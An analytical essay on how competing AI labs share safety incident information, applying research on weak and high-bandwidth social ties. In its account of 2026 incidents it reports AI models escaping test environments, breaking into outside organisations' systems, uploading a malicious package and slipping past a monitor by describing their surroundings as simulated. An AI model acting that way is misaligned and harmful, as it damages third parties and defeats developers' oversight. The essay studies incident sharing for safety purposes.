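# Weak Ties and High-Bandwidth Ties in Sharing AI Safety Incident Information Between Rival Labs

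## What AI labs have to tell one another after an incident

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other labs that develop the most capable AI models compete with one another, but they train models by similar methods, run similar safety tests and rely on much of the same public software. A safety failure at one lab may therefore exist unnoticed at the others. An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people and tools around it, caused harm or broke a safety limit. After an incident, somebody at the lab has to decide who at the rival labs ought to know, what to tell them, and whether to do it through a public post, a message to an acquaintance, a call between teams that already work together, or an industry body.

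On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. OpenAI's disclosure led to this discovery even though the causes differed. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, while a misconfiguration at Anthropic had left a connection open.

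### Six kinds of incident information

The least that one lab can send another is a bare alert that something has happened, with little detail. OpenAI's notice of 21 July served as one for Anthropic. An alert takes only a sentence or two to write, and it is useful because it prompts the receiving lab to look into the matter. A lab can also send one early. Under a disclosure process that OpenAI announced in September 2026, the company may issue an initial notice before it has finished investigating, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

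Indicators give the receiver something to search for, and test cases give it something to run. An indicator is a trace that an event leaves behind, such as the name of a malicious file or the address of a server. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the relevant indicators. A test case recreates the conditions of a failure so that labs can test other models under them. Anthropic later built several, some from its own incidents and some from incidents that other companies had disclosed. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Indicators are short strings and a test case fits in a file, so both are easy to send, though a test case also needs a suitable environment to run in. A test case may still be too sensitive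 to publish. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry non-profit through which member labs share safety and security information, plans to circulate some tools that it considers too sensitive for public release, according to its progress update *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

Sometimes the useful fact is the name of a shared tool or supplier. Anthropic named Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, so any other customer of that firm could tell which of its own tests to check first. A name is easy to write down, but it may be the most awkward item to publish because it can lose the supplier business and start an argument about blame. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

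The diagnosis is harder to share, partly because it can change. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. The models had, after all, been told they were in a simulation without internet access. By early September Anthropic had revised that view. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, altered the evidence in front of them and checked whether their actions changed. They concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. They found no single root cause in the training. A rival that had acted on the July diagnosis alone might have sealed its test network without changing its models. To use a diagnosis well, a lab needs to know the evidence behind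 it and how sure the investigators are, and it will usually have questions.

A lab may also share its fix and the fix's drawbacks. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. That step is easy to describe, but another lab considering it would want to know how long such a halt lasts and what work it delays. Some fixes take little effort, such as telling the model exactly which systems it may touch. Others involve a tradeoff because, as Anthropic pointed out, internet access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous. The details of these drawbacks are mostly figures and dates, which are easy to write down but can reveal something about the lab's schedule to a competitor.

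The last thing labs have to share is the skill of detecting the problem, which is hard to convey in writing. Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to go through the transcripts and missed a batch of tests that had also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A description like this leaves out how to know which records exist, which signs are misleading, and what a monitor will miss. One set of monitors that Anthropic tested, for example, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

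### Ties, bandwidth and knowledge on paper

In sociology, a tie is a lasting contact between two people or two organisations through which information can pass. Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, its intimacy, and the services they do each other. Two safety researchers who chat once a year at a conference have a weak tie, while two former colleagues who still confide in each other and trade favours have a strong one.

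The bandwidth of a tie is how much information passes through it in a given time, which is separate from how close the people are. A high-bandwidth tie carries frequent, detailed exchange in both directions. Engineers assigned to a joint investigation may spend hours a day on calls without ever growing close, while old friends who only exchange a greeting every New Year have a tie with almost no bandwidth. People tend to talk most with those they like, so closeness and bandwidth often occur together, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

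Knowledge also differs in how easily people can use it without help from whoever it came from. Codified knowledge is written down fully enough for a stranger to use, like a recipe or a list of malicious addresses. Complex knowledge is hard to write down, or makes sense only together with other parts of a system. An investigator's sense that a transcript looks wrong is complex because it is hard to put into words. A threshold setting from another lab's monitoring software is just a number, but it is complex because it is useless without the rest of the software.

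The 2026 cases suggest that alerts, indicators and supplier names are codified almost from the start, and test cases nearly so. The outline of a fix is codified too, but the judgement of whether the fix is worth its drawbacks is less so. Diagnosis and detection skill are the most complex. This ordering is a judgement from a handful of published cases, and nobody appears to have measured how much of each kind of knowledge is lost when it is written down. The ordering can also change. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could build on its analysis, and each such transcript or test case turns a little of what the investigators learned into something a stranger can use. But producing them takes weeks, and a rival with the same fault may need the knowledge sooner.

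### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among labs, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law generally requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, which falls mainly to the affected lab's own technical, legal and security teams.

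The events of 2026 included examples of responding, reporting and sharing. Anthropic responded by halting its tests and contacting the organisations that its models had broken into. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's authorities. Anthropic also shared information through a public account in which it asked other labs to carry out similar reviews.

A lab can meet all its legal duties after an incident and still leave its rivals uninformed, because its report goes to an authority that may never pass it on. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share the lessons of an incident routinely across the industry. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, does not fill this gap. It told a workshop at the US National Institute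 of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

According to the FMF's brief, organisations that already have relationships with the relevant outside parties respond better than those that try to build them under pressure. The *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) after a large national exercise, similarly lists among its findings that established relationships are key to effective coordination in a highly technical and automated field. Organisers drew this lesson from a conventional cyber defence drill without measuring anyone's ties, so it only makes the same pattern plausible among AI labs.

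### Why near misses depend on voluntary sharing

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. For example, mistakenly leaving a test machine connected to the internet is a near miss if no model uses the connection, but an incident if a model uses it to break into a company. Near misses are worth collecting because they are likely to be more common than accidents and can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, as Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

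Most near misses escape mandatory reporting because a legal duty needs a threshold, usually one based on harm. The FMF's brief argues that a duty broad enough to catch every anomaly would bury the serious reports and could discourage labs from volunteering early warnings, so voluntary channels suit near misses better. The FMF's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in this argument, but the worry about volume is reasonable. The threshold can be very high in practice. GovAI notes that officials in California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That was a real intrusion into another company's systems, so an open connection that nobody used would not meet the threshold either.

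GovAI recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and that governments try "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. US agencies have chosen a voluntary approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, asks labs to set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as incidents ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI). Hoefer writes that the guidance also opens channels for reporting both to the agencies.

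The labs would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, so an event that could have done real-world harm but did not is a near miss. The agencies' definition is based on control. Under it, an AI agent causes an incident when it takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises its operator's safeguards by doing so, whether or not it affects an outsider. A model that escapes its test environment but touches nothing beyond it would be a near miss under the first definition and an incident under the second. Kai Chen, a research lead on alignment at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin in September 2026 that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

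A lab can also easily keep quiet about a near miss, because there is no victim to complain and often nobody outside the lab knows that anything happened. But as Hoefer observes, a frank account of what failed and when the engineers knew about it is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent a repetition. Whether a rival hears of a near miss therefore depends largely on whether someone at the first lab wants to share it and trusts their contact at the rival.

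### Two candidate answers and the evidence for them

Research on social networks offers two views of what kind of contacts a lab's staff should have at rival labs. They conflict only if a lab has to rely on one kind of contact for everything. The first view is that weak ties bring news, because acquaintances move in different circles and hear things that close colleagues do not. This suggests that staff should have many acquaintances at rival labs. The second is that frequent, detailed contact conveys what is hard to explain, because the receiver can ask questions and try things out. This suggests that staff should have a few working relationships in which they exchange a lot of information.

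The evidence comes mostly from outside AI. It includes mathematical and sociological arguments about networks, studies and experiments on how information moves within companies and among their contacts, and surveys of and interviews with engineers who help their counterparts at competing firms. It also draws on comparisons with safety-critical industries, such as the nine case studies of incident reporting in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

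The record on the labs themselves consists of company posts, FMF documents, government guidance and journalism. These sources document what a lab announced and when, but seldom who telephoned whom beforehand or whether a call explained something the post left out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the practical details of the FMF's sharing agreement unclear. The FMF has since written that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it did not specify in its brief which contacts carried the information or how often people used them. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the May workshop, still listed incident information sharing among the subjects for further work.

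Almost no research directly measures ties between AI labs. To test either answer for these labs, a researcher would need to know how often staff at rival labs speak, how close they are, and what each side learned from the other after a particular incident. The public record contains fragmentary information about what labs learned from each other, and almost nothing about how often their staff speak or how close they are.

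## The arguments for weak ties and for frequent contact

The case for weak ties rests on a short argument about who knows whom, which Granovetter (1973) set out in *The Strength of Weak Ties*. He used no formulas and, as Watts points out in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, only a handful of statistics. The case for frequent contact came later, from researchers who accepted much of his reasoning but asked how much new information a person receives in a given time.

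### Why a strong tie is rarely a bridge

Granovetter thought tie strength was probably a weighted sum of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual services, and left the weights to later studies. The four usually rise and fall together, though each can vary somewhat on its own. His argument only requires that people can roughly agree on whether a tie is strong, weak or absent. He counted a nodding acquaintance with a neighbor as an absent tie, so even a weak tie involves some real interaction.

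Granovetter's premise is that the stronger the tie between two people, Ana and Ben, the larger the share of their combined contacts who have ties to both. One reason is the time that friends spend together. If Ana spends 60% of her time with Ben and 40% with Carla, and these times are independent, all three will be together 24% of the time, so Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other. Close friends also tend to be alike, so if Ben and Carla are both close to Ana, they probably resemble each other and will get on. And if Ben and Carla know of each other, anything short of a good relationship between them creates strain, because each wants to share their close friend Ana's feelings about the other. All three effects are weaker when Ana's ties to Ben and Carla are weak.

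The premise makes it unlikely that Ana has strong ties to both Ben and Carla while Ben and Carla have no tie at all. Granovetter called this pattern the forbidden triad. As evidence, he cited Davis's analysis of 651 sociograms, which are charts of who chooses whom as a friend. In 90% of them, the pattern occurred less often than it would by chance. To keep the derivation simple, Granovetter then exaggerated and assumed that it never occurs.

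A bridge is a tie that is the only path between two parts of a network. Suppose Ana has strong ties to both Ben and Carla. Because the forbidden triad never occurs, Ben and Carla must have a tie too. News can then get from Ana to Ben through Carla, so the tie between Ana and Ben is not a bridge. The same holds if Ben has the other strong tie. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which can happen in a small group but is unlikely in a large network. Bridges in a large network are therefore likely to be weak ties, though many weak ties are not bridges.

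In a large network, two people who share a tie are nearly always connected by another path too, so Granovetter also defined a local bridge, a tie whose two ends would be more than two steps apart without it. If an engineer at one lab knows an engineer at another, and the only other route between them runs through a former colleague and then a supplier, their tie is a local bridge of degree three, because the detour has three links. The longer the detour, the more the tie matters, since each retelling takes effort and distorts the message. The same derivation applies to local bridges. When someone has strong ties to two people, those two usually know each other, which creates a two-step detour, so a strong tie is rarely a local bridge.

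### How far news travels

Granovetter gives the example of a rumour. If someone tells it to all their close friends, and the friends do the same, many people will hear it two or three times because they have friends in common. If each person is a little less keen to repeat it than the one before, the rumour will die out within a few cliques. Acquaintances are more likely to take it to people who have not heard it. In a footnote, Granovetter added that if nobody lost interest, the whole population would eventually hear the rumour through either kind of tie, and weak ties would only make it spread faster.

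Each retelling probably makes news of an unpublished incident much less likely to spread further, because everyone who repeats it takes a risk with their employer's confidential information. If so, such news will rarely travel through long chains of contacts, and a lab will hear it only if one of its staff has a direct or nearly direct contact at the lab concerned. This is an inference from the rumour example, and nobody seems to have traced such a chain.

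The evidence in 1973 was suggestive. Rapoport and Horvath had asked 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school to list their eight best friends in order. Starting from small random groups, they counted the pupils they could reach by following only first and second choices, then only second and third choices, and so on. They reached the fewest through first and second choices and the most through seventh and eighth. In another experiment, white volunteers tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger through a chain of personal contacts. The booklet reached the target in 50% of chains where the first white sender to pass it to a Black recipient described that person as an acquaintance, compared with 26% where the sender described them as a friend.

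Granovetter also interviewed professionals, technical staff and managers who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found their new job through a contact, 27.8% saw that contact once a year or less, 55.6% saw them more than once a year but less than twice a week, and 16.7% saw them at least twice a week. Granovetter concluded that acquaintances' access to different circles mattered more than close friends' presumably greater motivation to help. But Donald Light pointed out to him that most of a person's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if they were no better than strong ones. Granovetter had no data on how many acquaintances people had, and called the objection inconclusive.

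People who change employers create bridging ties between their old circle and their new one. Granovetter thought that in small, well-defined technical specialties, these moves build an elaborate structure of weak ties between workplaces, and that maintaining these ties may be the most important result of professional meetings. Frontier AI safety looks like this kind of specialty.

### What Granovetter conceded in 1983

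Ten years later, Granovetter (1983) reviewed the studies that had tested the argument or built on it, in a paper with the same main title, *The Strength of Weak Ties*. He stressed that weak ties have special value only when they act as bridges, and that most weak ties might not be bridges. A tie to someone met through a friend is not a bridge, because the friend already provides a path. Similarly, if five people at one lab already know the same safety researcher at a rival, a sixth person's tie to that researcher brings the lab almost no additional news.

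The review also covers the advantages of strong ties. Close contacts are more motivated to help and are usually easier to reach. In Granovetter's job study, people who had been out of work were more likely to have used strong ties, even if their friends had little information to offer. Boorman got a similar result from a mathematical model, which assumed that strong ties take more time to maintain and that people offer job news to their close contacts first. In the model, when unemployment is unlikely, it is rational to put all one's time into weak ties, but when it is likely, the only stable outcome is for everyone to keep only strong ones. If the same holds for labs, a lab that expects to need urgent help should not rely on weak ties alone.

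In Weimann's study of a kibbutz with 280 members, weak ties carried gossip between groups, but information passed through strong ties moved faster and was more credible and influential. This can still be consistent with the rumour example, because a message may pass quickly between friends and never leave their circle. For an alert about an AI incident, credibility may matter as much as reach. A safety team may not stop its tests to investigate a vague report from someone its members barely know.

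The review's most direct test of the derivation was Friedkin's survey of 97 biologists at an American university. All eleven local bridges he found between them were weak ties. Since 69% of all the ties were weak, this would have happened by chance less than 2% of the time. But Friedkin doubted that information regularly passed through such ties. If a regular flow depends on several short paths between two people, a local bridge makes the flow possible without making it likely. Granovetter accepted that this part of the case was incomplete, because researchers still had to show that something important flowed across the bridges. He called the test results encouraging but not conclusive.

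Neal (2024), in *The not-so-forbidden triad*, restated the assumptions as three statements and tested them with data on 56 social networks: people with stronger ties have more contacts in common, no strong tie is a bridge, and every bridge is weak. The networks satisfied or nearly satisfied some of these statements but not all. Neal then simulated how information spreads in networks that break the assumptions in the ways real networks commonly do. In the simulations, access to new information depended on having bridging ties, whatever their strength, and high-bandwidth bridges were more useful than low-bandwidth ones.

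That result may matter more for rival labs than for the friendship circles Granovetter had in mind. His premise relies on friends of friends meeting, but two close friends at competing labs may keep their colleagues apart for years. They work in different buildings, under confidentiality rules, and have good reason not to talk about work in a mixed group. Strong ties that bridge two labs could therefore be less rare than the derivation suggests. This is speculation, but it would mean that a lab could sometimes have one contact who both knows something different and talks often.

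### Volume against variety

Granovetter's answer to Light contained the starting point for the opposing view. He noted that one could also expect information to flow through ties in proportion to the time people spend together, and that this would predict much more information through strong ties. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, took up this footnote. They asked at what rate a person receives new information, which they treated as separate from how new each piece is:

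*new items per month = items received per month × share of them that are new*

A diverse network, in which a person's contacts mostly do not know one another, raises the share of information they receive that is new. But Aral and Van Alstyne argue that it also lowers the number of items they receive. People in a close-knit group run into one another often, and social pressure and habits of cooperation encourage them to make time for each other. Contacts scattered across separate groups meet the person less often and have less motivation to make time for them. Email data from an executive recruiting firm supported this trade-off, and Aral and Dhillon (2019), in *Unpacking Novelty*, confirmed it at a digital media firm.

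Aral and Van Alstyne illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary people. Alex has two contacts who have never met and, except where the table shows otherwise, know entirely different things. Beth has two contacts who are close to each other and know the same things. In the base case, each contact knows about four topics, and Alex receives two items from each of his contacts while Beth receives three from each of hers. All four of Alex's items are new. Beth's first contact gives her three new items, and her second has a three-in-four chance of mentioning the one topic she has not yet heard about. Beth therefore expects 3.75 new items, slightly fewer than Alex. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

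| Situation | New items for Alex | New items for Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex receives one item per contact, Beth four | 2 | 4 |
| Alex's two contacts share half their topics | 3 | 3.75 |
| Each contact knows about 12 topics | 4 | 5.25 |
| Everyone's topics change halfway through | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, Beth hears from one contact before the change and from the other after it, so nothing is repeated.

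In the base case Beth receives six items and Alex four, so the comparison is not between equal efforts. A person who could divide the same number of items among more varied contacts would do better than either of them. Aral and Van Alstyne answer that people cannot choose freely, because close contacts offer more and are more willing to respond. This seems reasonable for colleagues in one firm but less certain between rival labs, where an employee who likes a counterpart very much may still have instructions to say nothing. Aral and Van Alstyne also note that people in competitive settings often withhold information they know would interest someone else.

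### Three conditions, applied to rival labs

The changes in the table correspond to three conditions that determine whether variety or volume brings more new information: how much the contacts' information overlaps, how broad their knowledge is, and how quickly it changes. Aral and Van Alstyne did not study AI labs, so applying these conditions to AI labs is an inference.

Variety among a person's contacts is less valuable the more their knowledge overlaps. For AI incidents, the overlap depends largely on whether the lab involved has published anything. Before it does, its staff know something that nobody at other labs knows, so a researcher with one acquaintance at each of four labs will hear of more incidents than one with four acquaintances at the same lab. After a public post, contacts at any lab can repeat the same outline, and it becomes more useful to talk at length with someone who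 knows more than the post contains. For flaws in public software, overlap is probably high from the start because engineers at all the labs can read the same warnings.

Frequent contact is more useful when the other person knows many different things. Someone who knows only that a model got out of its test environment can pass that on in a single message, and further conversation will add little. An investigator who has spent weeks reading transcripts knows which explanations failed, which records were missing and which monitors gave false alarms, and can convey very little of this in two messages a month. The best kind of contact with a lab may therefore depend on whom one knows there.

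High-bandwidth ties also have an advantage when the refresh rate is fast, meaning that information changes quickly, as it can during an investigation. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August 2026, after announcing three, and by early September it had revised its view of what caused them. A rival who spoke to Anthropic only in July would have had an outdated account. In quieter periods, an occasional conversation could be enough to keep up. Aral and Van Alstyne use the example of desirable jobs, which people with frequent contacts hear about and take before the news reaches anyone else. A safety warning is just as useful to a lab if another lab heard it first, but delay still matters because the lab may keep running the same faulty test in the meantime.

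### A toy calculation

In an invented example of the trade-off, an engineer has two contacts at a rival lab. The weak tie is an acquaintance who sends two messages a month, 80% of which contain something new. The frequent tie is a working contact who sends 20 messages a month, but only 20% contain anything new because this contact follows the same subjects as the engineer. In the third row, the overlap has risen to 95%, so only 5% of the frequent tie's messages are new.

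| Tie | Messages a month | Share that is new | New items a month | Time for 12 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 6 months |
| Frequent | 20 | 20% | 4 | about 18 days |
| Frequent, 95% overlap | 20 | 5% | 1 | about 18 days |

The engineer gets more than twice as many new items from the frequent tie as from the weak one, even though most of the frequent tie's messages are repetition. The frequent tie stays ahead until the share of its messages that is new falls to 8%, when each tie yields 1.6 new items. Overlap here means how much the engineer already knew, whereas Aral and Van Alstyne's condition concerns how much the contacts know in common.

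A defender of weak ties could reply that the engineer should compare ties by message rather than by contact. Ten acquaintances at two messages each would take the same 20 messages a month as the frequent tie and bring 16 new items, four times as many. The reply is a good one if the acquaintances know different things. If they all work at two labs and have heard the same stories, many of the 16 items will be duplicates, and the kind of overlap Aral and Van Alstyne describe becomes decisive. Finding and keeping up with ten acquaintances also takes effort that the message count doesn't include.

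The last column assumes that the engineer needs 12 exchanges of question and answer to understand a diagnosis, and that every message is used for this. That takes six months through the weak tie and about 18 days through the frequent one. The share that is new doesn't affect these times, because the engineer is asking one person to explain one thing. Ten acquaintances would not help much either, unless several had worked on the same investigation and could continue where the last one stopped. If Anthropic's July diagnosis had required 12 exchanges, someone relying on the weak tie would have completed about three before Anthropic revised the diagnosis.

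The result depends heavily on the engineer needing 12 exchanges. If one were enough, the weak tie could supply it within about two weeks, which might be soon enough. The calculation also treats all new items as equally valuable, although a single early alert about an unknown flaw could be worth more than everything else the engineer hears that year. A count of items is therefore a poor guide to how many acquaintances a lab's staff should have. It is more useful for showing why those acquaintances would struggle to explain a complicated failure.

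### Search and transfer

Hansen (1999), in *The search-transfer problem*, divided the use of someone else's knowledge into search, which is finding out who has useful knowledge, and transfer, which is getting that knowledge into use at the receiving end. Hansen argued that weak ties between a company's departments help with search but hinder transfer when the knowledge is complex.

According to AcaWiki's *The search-transfer problem*, Hansen hypothesised that weaker ties between departments shorten product development projects when the knowledge needed is codified and can stand alone, but lengthen them when it is unwritten and depends on other parts of a system. Data from projects at a large electronics company supported both hypotheses. The logic is that if a document contains everything a team needs, the difficult part is learning that it exists, and time spent on a close relationship adds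 little. If the knowledge depends on the rest of the other department's system, the team still has to work out how to use it after learning that it exists.

Aral and Van Alstyne give the example of a software module. A person can learn from a casual contact that the module exists, but needs help from a willing expert to get it working with all its instructions and context. The equivalent at an AI lab might be a monitor that looks for signs that a model has reached the open internet. An engineer could learn from a single sentence at a conference that a rival runs such a monitor. To build something similar, the engineer would need to know which logs it reads, how often it raises false alarms, and what it does when the model writes that its surroundings are only simulated. The person explaining would also need to learn something about the engineer's own systems so that the answers fit them.

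Transfer therefore takes more effort from the source than search does. Aral and Van Alstyne cite Reagans and McEvily's observation that passing on knowledge typically benefits the recipient but can burden the source. Two departments in one company at least share an employer that gains from the help. An engineer at a rival lab has no such reason to spend days on someone else's monitor, so motivation may be a larger obstacle between labs than it was in Hansen's setting.

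A lab that depended only on close contacts might get excellent explanations of problems it already knew about but miss others, while a lab that depended only on acquaintances might learn that a solution exists but be unable to use it. But the same contact can help with both search and transfer. An acquaintance who sends an alert can introduce the recipient to the investigator, or start talking with the recipient every day. Labs therefore need weak ties that can quickly become high-bandwidth ones. Haythornthwaite (2002), in *Strong, Weak, and Latent Ties and the Impact of New Media*, argued that people with strong ties adapt their means of communication to what they need to exchange, while people with weak ties depend on the means and procedures that organisations have set up. On this account, two friends at rival labs can move from email to a long call on their own, but two acquaintances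 may need their employers to have already arranged a suitable channel.

### Two meanings of bandwidth

People often use "bandwidth" both for the volume of information that passes through a tie in a given time and for the tie's capacity to convey something that is hard to explain. Aral and Van Alstyne define it as volume, but they also expect high-bandwidth exchanges to be more detailed and to deal better with ideas that depend on one another. High volume and the capacity to convey difficult ideas often occur together, but not always. An automated feed might send a rival lab 500 suspicious server addresses a day with no explanation. A two-hour call once a quarter, with both engineers looking at the same transcript, has a low volume over the year but may be enough to explain a difficult diagnosis.

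Northwestern University's *Multidimensional Understanding of Tie Strength* describes research on an email network that distinguished capacity, frequency and redundancy (how far a tie duplicates others) and found that the three were not highly correlated. If this is also true of contacts between labs, counting messages will not show which contacts can explain a problem. The finding also affects the toy calculation, which assumed that every message conveys an equal amount of a diagnosis. If a single long call could convey as much as 12 messages, the acquaintance who writes twice a month could explain the whole diagnosis in an afternoon, provided that both labs allowed the call. Years of regular contact would then matter less than being able to have one detailed conversation when needed.

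Neither kind of bandwidth requires friendship. *Tie Strength*, a chapter in a social networks textbook, notes that frequent interaction occurs in different types of relationship. Aral and Van Alstyne give the example of adults who feel much closer to their parents than to their coworkers but communicate with their coworkers more often.

Friendship may still affect what people are willing to say. Aral and Van Alstyne give five reasons why contacts who talk more should pass on more new information, and three could apply to people who merely work together. Colleagues learn what the other knows and needs, so they ask better questions and can volunteer what is relevant. They also get better at explaining things to each other, and they come up with new ideas while solving problems together. The other two reasons depend more on closeness. People with more interests in common talk about a wider range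 of subjects, and people who trust each other share sensitive information, while a weak tie typically gives access only to information that is not sensitive. A joint technical team from two labs could therefore explain approved findings very well without its members becoming friends. But without personal trust or a substitute for it, such as a clear agreement on what they may disclose and how the other side may use it, they might never mention an embarrassing near miss.

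### Complex knowledge and complex contagion

Research on networks also uses "complex" to describe how something spreads, which has little to do with how hard it is to explain. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a contagion complex if a person has to encounter it from at least two different sources before adopting it. In a simple contagion, one source is enough. For example, someone who hears a football score from one friend doesn't need to hear it from another before repeating it.

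The definition depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. Suppose that each conversation with a colleague has a 30% chance of persuading an engineer to try a new test. After five conversations with the same colleague, the chance that the engineer has been persuaded is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This is still a simple contagion, because one colleague was enough. If the engineer will not try the test until two other teams have adopted it, the contagion is complex, and repeated conversations with the first team alone will not be enough.

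Complex knowledge may need many exchanges with one source, while a complex contagion needs several sources, each of which may have to send only a short message. For example, one patient engineer can teach another lab how to run a monitor, which is complex knowledge. A decision to halt all cybersecurity tests is easy to understand, but it may spread as a complex contagion. Centola and Macy give several reasons why people wait for others, including doubts about whether a new practice works or is legitimate, and smaller downsides or greater benefits from some actions once others have joined in. All of these could apply to a halt, since a lab that stops its tests while its rivals continue may fall behind. If so, a very close relationship with one rival would not be enough to persuade a lab to stop, but news that three rivals had stopped might be.

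Information usually spreads by simple contagion, in which one contact is enough. Anthropic, for example, began searching its records in July after just one other lab made a disclosure. But Centola and Macy allow for exceptions, such as gossip that people do not believe until an independent source confirms it, and conclusions that someone can draw only by combining facts from two people. An unsourced rumour about a rival's model would probably be gossip of this kind. A safety team might ignore it the first time and start checking when they heard it from a second, unconnected person.

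Centola and Macy's models qualify one part of Granovetter's argument. He suggested in 1973 that people with many weak ties are best placed to spread risky or unusual practices, because such practices have to reach many people before they catch on. The models indicate that long ties, which connect otherwise distant parts of a network, can slow the spread of a practice when people wait for several others to adopt it, because a single acquaintance in another group is only one source. Such practices spread better across what Centola and Macy call wide bridges, where several ties link the same two groups and people on one side can see several adopters on the other. *Complex contagions*, a 2022 handbook chapter, adds that strong ties naturally create wide bridges because they cluster together.

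The objection does not always hold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that long ties also speed up complex contagions if adoption involves some noise, meaning that people occasionally adopt a practice before seeing as many others do so as they normally require. Among a few labs, one lab with cautious managers could provide that noise by halting its tests after hearing from a single rival, and the others would then have two examples to consider.

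## Studies and experiments on who passes on what

Researchers have tested these arguments mostly inside single companies, where they can survey staff or read email and then see how the work turned out. Nearly all the studies are observational, meaning the researchers recorded ties people had formed for their own reasons. The large exception is an experiment in which LinkedIn randomly varied the new contacts it suggested to millions of members.

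### Product teams at an electronics company

Hansen's 1999 study of 120 new-product projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company found that weak ties sped up projects when the knowledge was codified and slowed them down when it was complex. According to AcaWiki, the switch from benefit to disadvantage came within a realistic range of complexity.

Haas and Hansen (2007) point out that studies of knowledge sharing measure completion time less often than how much people shared or how difficult the transfer was. Completion time is a more demanding measure, because people can share a lot without giving the receiving team anything it can use. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be how soon it fixed a fault after a rival discovered the same one, which a count of calls and messages wouldn't show.

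Hansen (2002), in *Knowledge Networks*, found that direct relations between business units helped when knowledge was uncodified but did harm when it was codified, probably because maintaining those relations takes time. Two labs that held a weekly call mainly to exchange lists of malicious addresses would waste time in the same way.

Hansen's 2002 paper also argued that a contact in another unit, however good, helps a team little unless that unit's knowledge is relevant to the team's work. A lab that is a customer of Irregular, the firm whose test environments were involved in Anthropic's incidents, could use almost any detail about how those environments were connected. A lab that builds all its own might learn much less from talking to the same investigator for just as long.

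Hansen did not assign the ties, so something else could explain part of the pattern. Well-run divisions may have both good contacts and quick projects, and divisions with difficult products may have built close ties because they kept needing help. Statistical controls remove such differences only if the researcher has measured them. The ties were also between divisions, which can involve many people on each side. A division with strong ties could pass a hard question from one engineer to another until someone knew the answer. Two friends at rival labs can't do this, so their friendship may work less well than a strong tie between divisions.

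### Why strong ties sometimes fail

Haas and Hansen list several barriers to sharing knowledge. The knowledge may be hard to put into words, the people who have it may see the receiver as a competitor, or the two sides may not trust each other. Another barrier, for which they cite Szulanski (1996), is the receiver's limited absorptive capacity, or ability to take in new knowledge and use it. This ability depends largely on what the receiver already knows. An engineer who has spent a year reading AI agents' transcripts will understand another lab's account of a misleading transcript far more quickly than someone who has never read such transcripts.

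Low absorptive capacity is a problem at the receiving lab, so a stronger tie to the source may not help much. A lab with nobody who could follow the explanation would have to hire or train someone first. Frequent contact might still help a little, because the source can see where the receiver is stuck and go back a step. Absorptive capacity is probably a smaller problem among the leading labs than in most industries, since they all employ people who train and test similar models. It could be a bigger problem for a smaller company that uses the same public software but has no team investigating incidents.

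Perceived competition stands out on the list because the research was on units of the same firm. If people withhold information from colleagues at their own firm, they are likely to withhold more from a company trying to take their customers, though none of this research measured how much more.

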